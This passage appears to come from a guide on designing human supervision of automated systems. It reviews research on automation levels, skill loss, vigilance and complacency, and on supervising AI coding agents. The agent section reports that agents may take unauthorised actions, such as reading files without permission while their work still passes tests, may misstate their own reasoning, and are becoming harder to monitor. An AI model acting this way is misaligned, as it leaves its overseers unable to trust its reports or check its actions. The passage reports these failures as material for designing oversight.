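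A flight simulator experiment also supports the advice. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, asked 12 pilots to follow a path through the sky, correct any light or gauge that strayed from normal, and attack targets on the ground, all at the same time. Hancock automated only the attacks. Under full automation, the computer found, identified and fired at each target, while under partial automation the pilot did the firing.

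Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster when they kept the final decision to fire, although Hancock had predicted that full automation would leave them freer to do these other two tasks. He had told them to keep watching the automated attacks, and warned them that he would ask how many targets the computer had hit. Full automation had therefore replaced a short action with continuous watching, so pilots had to check the computer's work all the time instead of at the moment of firing.

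This was a small experiment with six-minute automated trials, and it did not measure how well pilots took over the attacks after a failure. It adds a reason to keep the last step with a person even if nobody expects them to have to take over, because watching a machine do something can take more attention than doing it.

In the refund shop, the boundary lies between the score and the recommendation. A supervisor who sees "30% chance that this claim is false" still has to decide what to do, while one who sees "recommended: pay" can agree without forming an opinion. The shop could easily try both designs, since they could run on the same software and differ by one line on the screen.

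### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies there. Their paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* points out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students. Two of the four used military personnel, one used air traffic controllers and one used airline pilots.

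The results of these four experiments look very different from the overall averages. The airline pilots performed better with more automation, but one of the military groups performed worse, and the other two experiments found no effect on routine performance. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect on that either. In 2014 there was therefore very little evidence for or against the trade-off among professionals.

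Jamieson and Skraaning say that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, models from human factors research had been of little use for predicting how people would perform. Their 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", lists control-room experiments going back to 1997.

Their most direct test is *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight crews of licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the behaviour of the plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In each scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice and deal with it. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite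 of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the stuck valve.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether the crews gained anything from automation that they might then lose. Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a real difference.

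Wickens and colleagues also argued that the study's measure of situation awareness partly tests general knowledge of the plant. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what the operator needs to know in an emergency.

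The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because the questions were about the problem under study. A designer would be unwise to ignore the same complaint from eight professional crews, even though people may rate a system badly because it is unfamiliar.

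Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and stood by their conclusion. To address the doubt about numbers, they added data from two more scenarios, and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They pointed out that the meta-analysis had included indirect measures of situation awareness, such as counting the people who followed a computer's wrong advice. Their complaint about double standards is fair and weakens the meta-analysis, but it doesn't make their own measure any better.

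The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis included few real operators in realistic settings, and they say it is an open question whether the effect applies there. The nuclear study is a good reason not to assume that results from students will hold for trained crews. But it cannot show that trained crews avoid the trade-off, because it measured only part of the trade-off and used doubtful tools to do so.

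### What counts as an automation failure

Wickens and colleagues disputed the remaining criticism, objecting that in the nuclear study a valve had failed, not the automation. They argued that in a proper test the procedure system itself would stop working or give wrong advice. A working system that helps people manage faults might well improve how they manage a stuck valve.

However, the procedure system could not continue its test with the valve stuck open, so the crew lost its help anyway. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) expands on this point, arguing that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. It reviews three aviation events that a narrow definition would leave out. In 2009, for example, a faulty altimeter on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 gave a false height to the system that controls engine thrust. The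 system reduced thrust, as designed for an aircraft about to touch down, but the aircraft was still in the air and crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam.

Skraaning and Jamieson sorted failures into three main kinds, each of which could occur in the refund shop:

- **Elementary failures**, in which a single automatic function is lost. The refund software crashes.
- **Systemic failures**, in which connected parts combine badly. The delivery company sends wrong dates, and the software correctly applies the shop's rules to them and pays hundreds of people whose parcels arrived on time.
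- **Breakdowns between people and automation**, such as a hidden change in how the system behaves. The software switches to more generous rules for the holidays and the supervisor doesn't know.

The supervisor would notice the crash within minutes but might not notice the wrong dates for weeks, because every refund would look correct on the screen. An experiment in which the automation suddenly stops is therefore a poor guide to how this supervisor would cope with the more dangerous failures.

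The article drew 15 commentaries, which disagreed about how broad the definition should be. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke wanted to widen it further and study failures within whole systems of people and machines. That would fit most accidents better, since they rarely have a single cause. But if every bad outcome counts as an automation failure, researchers can no longer say what they are testing. In 2024 there was little evidence on whether people respond differently to the three kinds, so the list is more useful for planning tests than for predicting their results.

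### Do designers need the levels?

Researchers also disagree about whether levels of automation are useful for design. David Kaber, who had run some of the 18 experiments, reopened the dispute with an article on the models' weaknesses. According to a response by Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepted that individual experiments conflicted and that human performance depends on more than how people process information. But he wanted to refine the levels and keep using them, because they were convenient and researchers had nothing better to offer designers.

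Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts poorly is not useful, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They gave examples from two industries that had tried using levels of automation. Several airlines started with strict definitions of the levels for their pilots, but found that pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic thrust and other features in different combinations, which do not fit on a single scale. The airlines then let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group discussed the levels over five or six meetings. When a member of the group asked a workshop in 2014 whether anybody was finding them useful, nobody said yes.

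Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach and argued that designers could simplify or elaborate it to suit their needs. In a later talk for NASA, he reduced the four stages to two: assessing the situation and deciding what to do. He also said that designers could reduce the harm from failures by making the automation's behaviour easier to see.

The airlines' experience is evidence against a single ladder of levels, but much weaker evidence against dividing the work into stages. A designer who fills in a table like the one for the four refund designs has to say who gathers the information, who interprets it, who decides and who acts. This is useful even if it predicts nothing, because it reveals any stage that nobody has thought about. But it is a mistake to use the table to predict how well people will perform.

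### What each refund design would cost

No general rule gives the right degree of automation, so the shop has to estimate the consequences for its own work. It can start with an expected-cost calculation, which multiplies the cost of each kind of error by how often that error is expected to occur.

Suppose a wrong payment costs the shop $300, the supervisor's time costs $40 an hour, and the supervisor can use any spare time for other work. As before, the software decides 240 claims in a shift and gets two wrong. Checking every claim takes six hours, and checking the 24 flagged claims takes two. Assume for now that one of the two errors is among the flagged claims.

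| Arrangement | Cost of checking | Wrong payments that remain, on average | Cost of those payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | $0 | 2 | $600 | $600 |
| Check everything, catch 80% of errors | $240 | 0.4 | $120 | $360 |
| Check everything, catch 40% of errors | $240 | 1.2 | $360 | $600 |
| Check flagged claims, catch 80% of the errors among them | $80 | 1.2 | $360 | $440 |

If the supervisor catches 80% of errors whether checking every claim or only the flagged ones, the shop should check every claim. But a supervisor who examines 240 claims to find two errors may not stay that alert, as a later section explains. If the detection rate falls to 40%, the six hours of checking save only as much as they cost, so the shop might as well not check at all. Checking only flagged claims is then cheapest, as long as the supervisor still catches 80% of the errors among them.

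The shop can also work out the detection rate at which its decision would change. Checking everything costs $240 plus $600 times the share of errors that the supervisor misses. This equals the $440 cost of flagging when the supervisor catches two thirds of the errors. The shop should check everything if the supervisor catches more than that, and use the flags if the supervisor catches less. The manager therefore needs to know only whether the detection rate is above or below two thirds.

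The quality of the flags matters as much as the supervisor's alertness. If the flagged items included both errors, flagging would cost $200 and would easily be the best choice. If they included neither, it would cost $680, which is worse than no checking, because the shop would pay for two hours of checking that could not find an error. If the software flagged items at random, they would include an average of 0.2 errors per shift, and flagging would cost $632.

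Flagging saves four hours compared with checking everything, but the shop gains $160 from this only if the supervisor can do something useful in those hours. If the flags arrive evenly, the free time comes in pieces of 15 minutes. If the supervisor can't use them and the shop pays for the whole shift anyway, the time spent checking adds no cost. Checking everything then costs $120 at the 80% detection rate and $360 at the 40% rate, while flagging costs $360, so checking everything is never the worse choice at these rates, although the job may be miserable.

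So far the calculation covers only ordinary shifts. Suppose that on one shift in a hundred, wrong delivery dates cause 40 extra bad payments, which would cost $12,000 if nobody caught them. Averaged over all shifts, this adds $120 to the cost of no checking. If the detection rate stays at 80% and the flags still contain half the errors, it adds $24 to the cost of checking everything and $72 to the cost of flagging. The totals become $720 for no checking, $384 for checking everything and $512 for flagging, so checking everything now saves $128 over flagging, up from $80. But these figures assume that the supervisor spots wrong refunds as well on the hundredth shift, when the information on the screen is false, as on the other 99.

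## Working out what the supervisor must know

A supervisor who knows that delivery dates are sometimes false is more likely to spot refunds based on them. A designer therefore has to work out what the supervisor needs to know and whether doing the job will keep that knowledge fresh. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the job often won't keep it fresh.

### Bainbridge's argument

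Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes, with some examples from aircraft. The designers of these plants expected the supervisor to watch the automatic controls and, when they failed, to take over or call someone more experienced. She looked at each ability this requires.

Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced operators moved a plant to a new setting, they made few adjustments and the output went smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. Skills like this fade without practice, so a veteran who has spent years watching the automation may have only a beginner's skill when taking over. If the output then starts to swing, the supervisor will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. People usually have to take over because something has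 gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running.

The supervisor also needs long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves, to diagnose faults and to think of responses that nobody has written down. Bainbridge argued that watching doesn't maintain this knowledge, because people recall things efficiently only if they use them often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. She thought people who had only classroom teaching would understand little of what they were taught and remember less. In 1983, many supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were relying on these supervisors' skills, which the next generation would not have.

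Even an expert needs an up-to-date mental model of the process. According to Bainbridge, the model that people keep while controlling a plant by hand consists more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. For example, an operator may remember that a tank will need emptying in twenty minutes, but not its exact level. This model takes time to build, so some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. A supervisor who suddenly has to act after hours of watching must start without this model.

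Calling for help doesn't avoid these problems, because the person who comes may be out of practice too. People watching a display on which little happens also can't stay attentive for long, as the next section explains. Designers can add alarms, but then someone has to notice if an alarm fails. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as they did with the leaking reactor coolant described earlier.

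Bainbridge's last point was that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has an impossible task. A company installs a computer because it can decide faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria. The person checking it can't repeat its work in the time available, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the person's opinion should count when the two disagree.

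She supported her argument with a few studies and a lot of reasoning. She also knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Researchers can test her claims about fading skill and knowledge, and the spread of AI has given them new opportunities to do so.

### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for polyps, especially adenomas, a kind that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible polyps on the video as the doctor watches.

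In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had started using such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. That is one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined.

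This is a large drop, but nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random. According to the review, the season, the mix of patients or some longer trend could also explain it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

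| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If that explains the different results, the Polish result is more relevant to supervision, because a supervisor who takes over has usually been relying on the automation until that moment.

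The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a real loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they hardly relied on it. The confidence interval for their results includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and the first and last phases were on average 17 months apart, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better later, but the study covered only six doctors. Some experts probably get worse at unaided work while they rely on AI, but nobody yet knows how common this is or how long it lasts.

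### Skills that people never learn

Bainbridge had a different worry about the next generation, which was that they would never have the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 software developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. The developers had to learn Trio, and the researchers randomly gave half of them an AI chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

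The developers with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15% of the total points, but Shen and Tamkin call it a 17% difference, and Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding what is wrong with code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

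The effect seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Twelve developers relied on it to write or fix their code, and their three groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Another twelve asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that this comparison is only descriptive. Shen and Tamkin randomised access to AI, not how people used it, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start. Each group also had only two to seven people.

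The software news site InfoQ (2026) collected replies to the study, including one from Tom Smykowski, who argued that it measures how people learn a new library, not how AI affects programming ability in general. He is right. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show how the groups would compare after a month of using Trio. The study used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, an older model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, which do more of the work and don't require users to think of questions, but they did not test this.

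Studies outside programming suggest that how much people learn with AI depends on whether they do the practising themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. In another trial, 968 people who practised empathic communication themselves, while AI assessed and guided them, improved a great deal.

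### Judging a result you could not produce

Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because supervising AI-written code depends more on reading the code, debugging it and understanding the concepts behind it. This is a partial answer to Bainbridge, who treated checking a decision as if it meant making it again.

Checking a result is sometimes much easier than producing it. Suppose a computer reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97. Someone looking for those factors by hand might have to try 24 prime numbers, but can check the answer with one multiplication. In a reactor, a supervisor who could not have calculated the right flow of cooling water can still see whether the water level recovers.

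Other results are hard to check even for an expert. A doctor can check a polyp that an AI system has marked by looking at the spot, but if the system marks nothing, the doctor has to search the whole bowel to confirm that there are no polyps. A choice between two treatments is even harder to check, because a patient's recovery doesn't show whether the other treatment would have worked better.

A person can judge a result without being able to produce it if there is a test that is easier than the task and covers everything that matters. The evidence must also come from somewhere other than the machine and arrive while the person can still act. The water level meets these conditions as long as the gauge works and there is time to respond. Reading the refund software's explanation of its decision is an easy test, but the evidence comes from the software itself.

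Bainbridge's point is strong when there is no independent evidence, as the refund shop shows. The earlier cost estimates counted only the errors the supervisor misses, but supervisors also object to correct decisions. Suppose that on an average shift the supervisor catches 80% of the software's two errors and wrongly objects to 5% of its 238 correct decisions. The supervisor and the software will disagree on about 13.5 claims, and the software will be right on about 11.9 of them, or 88%. If the supervisor always has the last word, the shop will end up with about 12 wrong decisions instead of two.

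The shop would do much better to investigate each disagreement. If it settles every disputed claim by calling the customer, an average of 0.4 errors will remain. The supervisor then needs to know which claims to question and whom to call, but doesn't need to be a better judge than the software.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Different parts of a supervisor's job require different kinds of knowledge. In the 1970s, Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, distinguished three levels of behaviour, and designers still use this distinction.

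| Level | What the person does | Airline pilot | Refund supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Acts smoothly without thinking about each movement | Keeps the wings level by hand in gusty air | Moves through the claim screens without looking for the buttons |
| Rule | Recognises a familiar situation and applies a known rule | Carries out the memorised steps for an engine fire | Refuses a claim that arrived after the deadline |
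| Knowledge | Reasons from an understanding of how things work, because no rule fits | Works out why two altimeters disagree | Works out why 40 customers of one delivery company claim on the same day |

Automation usually takes over the routine work at the first two levels and leaves the third to people. Bainbridge saw a contradiction in how companies trained supervisors to follow written procedures, then relied on them to handle situations the procedures didn't cover. A supervisor who knows only the procedures won't know what to do in those situations.

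The levels describe behaviour, though, not types of people or tasks. Bainbridge warned that the same person may do the same task at different levels, depending on how uncertain the situation is. An experienced pilot levels the wings without thinking until the controls respond strangely, and then has to reason about every movement. So a designer who labels "flying by hand" as a skill has covered only the normal case.

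### Losing track of the machine's mode

A mode is a machine state that determines how the machine responds to an input. If operators mistake the mode, the machine may respond in a way they didn't intend. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The investigators' leading explanation was that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The same control could also set the rate of descent, and in that mode their entry meant 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times as fast as they would have intended.

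Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in their 1995 paper *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that keeping track of a machine's mode becomes harder as automation becomes more capable, because the machine can change modes by itself when it reaches a limit or a condition that someone set earlier. The supervisor can then lose track of the mode without having touched anything.

The problem is even worse if the supervisor doesn't know that the mode exists. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes. The aircraft had new software that was intended to make it handle like earlier 737s and could push its nose down. Boeing wanted pilots of those earlier models to fly the MAX without extra training, and it did not tell them about the software before the first crash. Better displays of the current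 mode would have helped these pilots only if they had also known what the mode did.

### Listing the knowledge

To find out what the supervisor must know, the designer can ask four questions about each function that the machine performs or shares. People who used to do the work by hand are a good source of answers, and the designer should ask them before they leave. Here are some answers for the refund shop if the supervisor checks only flagged claims.

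| Question | What the supervisor must know | How often the job uses this knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What does normal behaviour look like? | How many claims usually come from each delivery company, and what an ordinary claim contains | Rarely, because the supervisor sees only doubtful claims |
| What are the machine's modes and limits? | The software has normal rules and holiday rules, and can't tell whether a delivery date is true | A few times a year |
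| How would a failure show? | A crash stops all payments, while wrong dates produce many similar claims that all look correct | Wrong dates occur on one shift in a hundred |
| What can the supervisor do, and what will follow? | Reversing a payment affects one customer, while pausing the software leaves 30 claims an hour to decide by hand | Reversals on most shifts, pauses almost never |

The answers in the right-hand column show which knowledge supervisors will lose or never develop. A supervisor who works 220 shifts a year will encounter wrong delivery dates about twice a year on average. If these events are independent, the chance of getting through the first 100 shifts without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. About 11% of new supervisors would not encounter one in their first year.

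The designer should also note which of Rasmussen's levels each item involves and how quickly the supervisor will need it. Reversing a payment follows a rule and comes up on most shifts, so the supervisor gets practice on the job. Recognising wrong dates requires reasoning and comes up rarely, but the supervisor has time to look things up, so a chart of claims by delivery company might be enough. The most worrying items are those the supervisor rarely uses, has to reason about and needs immediately. Like the NRC, Bainbridge wanted automatic responses to failures that develop within seconds. If a reliable automatic response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

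### What a supervisor of AI agents has to follow

An AI coding agent can plan a change to a program, edit the files, run commands and test the result with little help. To follow its work, the supervisor has to understand its plans, its tool calls (requests to use other programs, for example to delete a file) and what it produces. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as more than people can easily keep up with.

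The same four questions apply, but the answers are less settled. An agent may do the same task differently each time, so the supervisor can't learn a single normal pattern. Its modes include its permissions, such as whether it must ask before running a command. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies as failures. These leave different signs. A test may reveal a mistake, but an agent that read files it had no permission to open can still produce a program that passes every test.

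Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise agents. They found four kinds of work:

- **Setting limits beforehand**, for example by listing files that the agent must never delete.
- **Planning with the agent**, often by breaking a large task into small pieces that are easier to check.
- **Watching the agent as it works**, which the developers rarely did.
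- **Reviewing the result**, which they talked about most.

The study also shows why a supervisor has to know the consequences of intervening. One developer said that when an agent went off course, giving it the right information did not correct it. The developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A supervisor who doesn't know this may spend a long time trying to correct an agent that they should have restarted.

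Several developers found the agents' code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One spent quite a while trying to understand a program just to make a small change, such as changing the font size. To save time, developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the results for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar.

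Tests can be a good way to judge code that a person could not have written, but only if they cover what matters. One developer said that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured everything the designers wanted. Somebody would then have to understand the tests instead of the code, well enough to notice what they leave out. A plan is weaker evidence than tests, because the agent may not have followed it.

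Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the riskiest shortcut, because the supervisor is least likely to notice an error there. One developer released a feature in the programming language Go after knowing the language for about a month. The developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents helps if they make different mistakes, but agents trained on similar data may well make the same ones.

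Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but they did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. That reason applies less to the longer tasks that agents now carry out.

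Developers worry about losing the knowledge they need. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom agents have, surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about gradually losing their understanding of the code. These problems could make each other worse, because a developer who understands less of the code will miss more of the bugs.

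Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but that text can be wrong. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, but sounded just as confident. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. In the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected. A supervisor therefore needs to know how to check what an agent did from other evidence, such as the files it changed, the commands it ran and the data it sent elsewhere.

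## Predicting boredom, fatigue and missed signals

A supervisor who knows what a failure looks like can still miss one when nothing has gone wrong for hours. Fitts and his co-authors warned of this in 1951, when psychologists had already begun to measure the problem. Psychologists still disagree about its cause, and this matters to designers because each explanation predicts risk in a different kind of job.

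### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines. He reproduced the main features of their work in a laboratory. Participants watched a pointer, like the hand of a clock, move in regular jumps against a plain white background. Occasionally it made a double jump, which they had to report. During a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

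This decline in the detection of rare signals over a watch is called the vigilance decrement. Most later studies found a similar curve, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) puts most of the decline in the first 15 minutes.

The curve is an average over many people, and individuals rarely follow it closely. Some studies find no decrement. A designer can expect a group of supervisors to detect less after half an hour of watching, but can't use the curve to predict when a particular supervisor will miss something.

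### Why detection falls

An early explanation for the decrement was that watching gives people too little stimulation, so they become less alert. This fits Mackworth's finding that amphetamine reduced the decrement. However, heart rate and skin conductance, two common measures of alertness, don't reliably rise and fall with performance.

A later version of this explanation adds mind-wandering, in which bored people turn their attention from the screen to their own more interesting thoughts. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several findings that support it. People did worse when they had only an undemanding watch than when they also had a second task, and they did better when researchers made the watch more varied. People also reported more unrelated thoughts as a session went on.

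Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, proposed instead that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a job demands little. Young and Birrell, in *Task pre-loading*, describe how a sudden increase in work can then overwhelm someone who could normally cope with it. A supervisor whose mind has wandered may not notice an alarm, while one whose capacity has shrunk may notice it immediately and then struggle to respond. An experiment that measures only total response time can't distinguish between these two failures.

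The third explanation, nearly the opposite of the first, is that watching is demanding. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue that the watcher has to decide over and over whether a signal is present, with no chance to rest, which uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Grier et al. (2003) also attribute the decrement to a loss of resources, and note that watching can be highly stressful. In line with this explanation, performance tends to fall further when signals are harder to distinguish, and further still when people are short of sleep.

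These resources are hard to define. Helton and Russell (2015) mean the particular executive processes people use to control their own thinking, not willpower in general. Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009), in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*, used blood flow in the brain as a physical sign of them. But Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, point out that blood flow shows how much oxygen reaches a part of the brain, not how much that part uses. A mental task changes local blood flow by 5% at most, and the brain's total energy use stays almost constant. A shortage of fuel in the brain is therefore unlikely to be why people stop noticing signals, although the work may still wear them out in some other way.

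A fourth explanation, which combines parts of the others, is that the amount of attention available stays the same but people gradually lose control over where it goes. Their minds drift towards their own thoughts by default, and staying focused on the task seems less and less worthwhile when signals are rare.

| Explanation | When detection should be worst | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
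| Too little stimulation | In easy, monotonous jobs | Unrelated thoughts increase, and a livelier task helps |
| Shrinking capacity | When heavy demand suddenly follows a quiet spell | People notice the problem but can't do work they could normally manage |
| Exhausted resources | When signals are faint and decisions constant | Watching feels like hard work, and rest helps |
| Weakening control of attention | In long watches with little reward | A reward brings attention back to the task |

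No explanation accounts for all the evidence. Researchers have found worse performance in both very easy and very hard tasks. One study found a decrement with low and high mental load but none with a moderate load, which suggests the first and third explanations could both be right, each for a different kind of job. But later studies have not always reproduced that result. Rewards improve performance, as the fourth explanation predicts, but only briefly.

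Both of the refund shop's designs therefore carry risks. Checking every claim could exhaust the operator with constant decisions. If the operator checks only the flagged claims, there are long gaps between decisions, so the operator is more likely to get bored and to be caught off guard if 40 claims with wrong delivery dates arrive together.

### How a dull job can be tiring

Chong and Baldwin distinguish three kinds of fatigue. Active fatigue comes from a prolonged heavy mental load. Passive fatigue comes from a job with too little stimulation. Sleep-related fatigue comes from lack of sleep or from working during the body's normal sleep hours.

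One explanation for passive fatigue is that the brain weighs the costs of a task against its rewards. At the start of a shift, paying attention seems worth the effort. As the shift goes on, the effort feels greater and the rewards become too predictable to be satisfying, so the brain begins to look for something better to do. The locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem, helps control this by adjusting how narrowly a person focuses. When its baseline activity is moderate, people respond well to what matters and ignore the rest, but when it is too high or too low, they are easily distracted.

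A supervisor with nothing to do must therefore keep pulling their attention back to a job that doesn't hold their interest, which takes effort even though the job itself requires hardly any. In one experiment that Chong and Baldwin describe, a system turned good driving into a game with rewards, and the drivers became tired later and left their lane by accident less often. They were driving by hand, so the result may not apply to people who only watch a car drive itself.

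The kind of fatigue also affects how a designer should respond. Extra activity might help a bored supervisor but would make things worse for an overloaded one, even though both might say they were tired.

### Complacency

A supervisor who is neither tired nor bored may still miss a failure because they are attending to something else. Researchers call it complacency when a supervisor checks an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants.

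The refund shop can calculate how much checking is worthwhile. With the costs and error rates used earlier, each check takes $1 of an alert supervisor's time and prevents an average of $2 in wrong payments. A supervisor who skips checks to do less valuable work is complacent. But if the software improved to one error in 240 claims, a check would only break even, and with fewer errors, skipping some checks would be sensible.

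*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail the method of an experiment in which 24 adults each used a simple flight simulation with three tasks. Participants steered a target with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at the right level, while the computer watched four gauges for faults.

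Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the computer detected one, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key. For half the participants, the computer's reliability was constant, at 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for some and nine (56.25%) for the rest. For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

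People whose automation varied soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed, far more than people whose automation was constant. The researchers then switched off the automatic detection for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

More surprisingly, constant rates of 87.5% and 56.25% produced no significant difference. People became complacent even with a computer that missed seven faults in every 16, so they did not do so just because the machine was good. The researchers suggested that people form an opinion of a machine early and keep it unless the machine's behaviour changes. Another possibility is that each change in reliability caught the participants' attention and reminded them to look at the gauges.

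When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation was constant or variable. This is the best reason to treat complacency and the vigilance decrement as separate problems. Complacency depends on other work competing for attention, while the decrement can occur when watching is the only work.

Two features of the experiment probably encouraged complacency. First, the researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, though they also warned that the computer was not completely reliable. Second, participants received feedback when they caught a fault, but a fault they missed corrected itself after ten seconds. Many real jobs also lack feedback on missed faults. A refund supervisor who misses a wrong payment may never hear about it, because the customer has no reason to complain.

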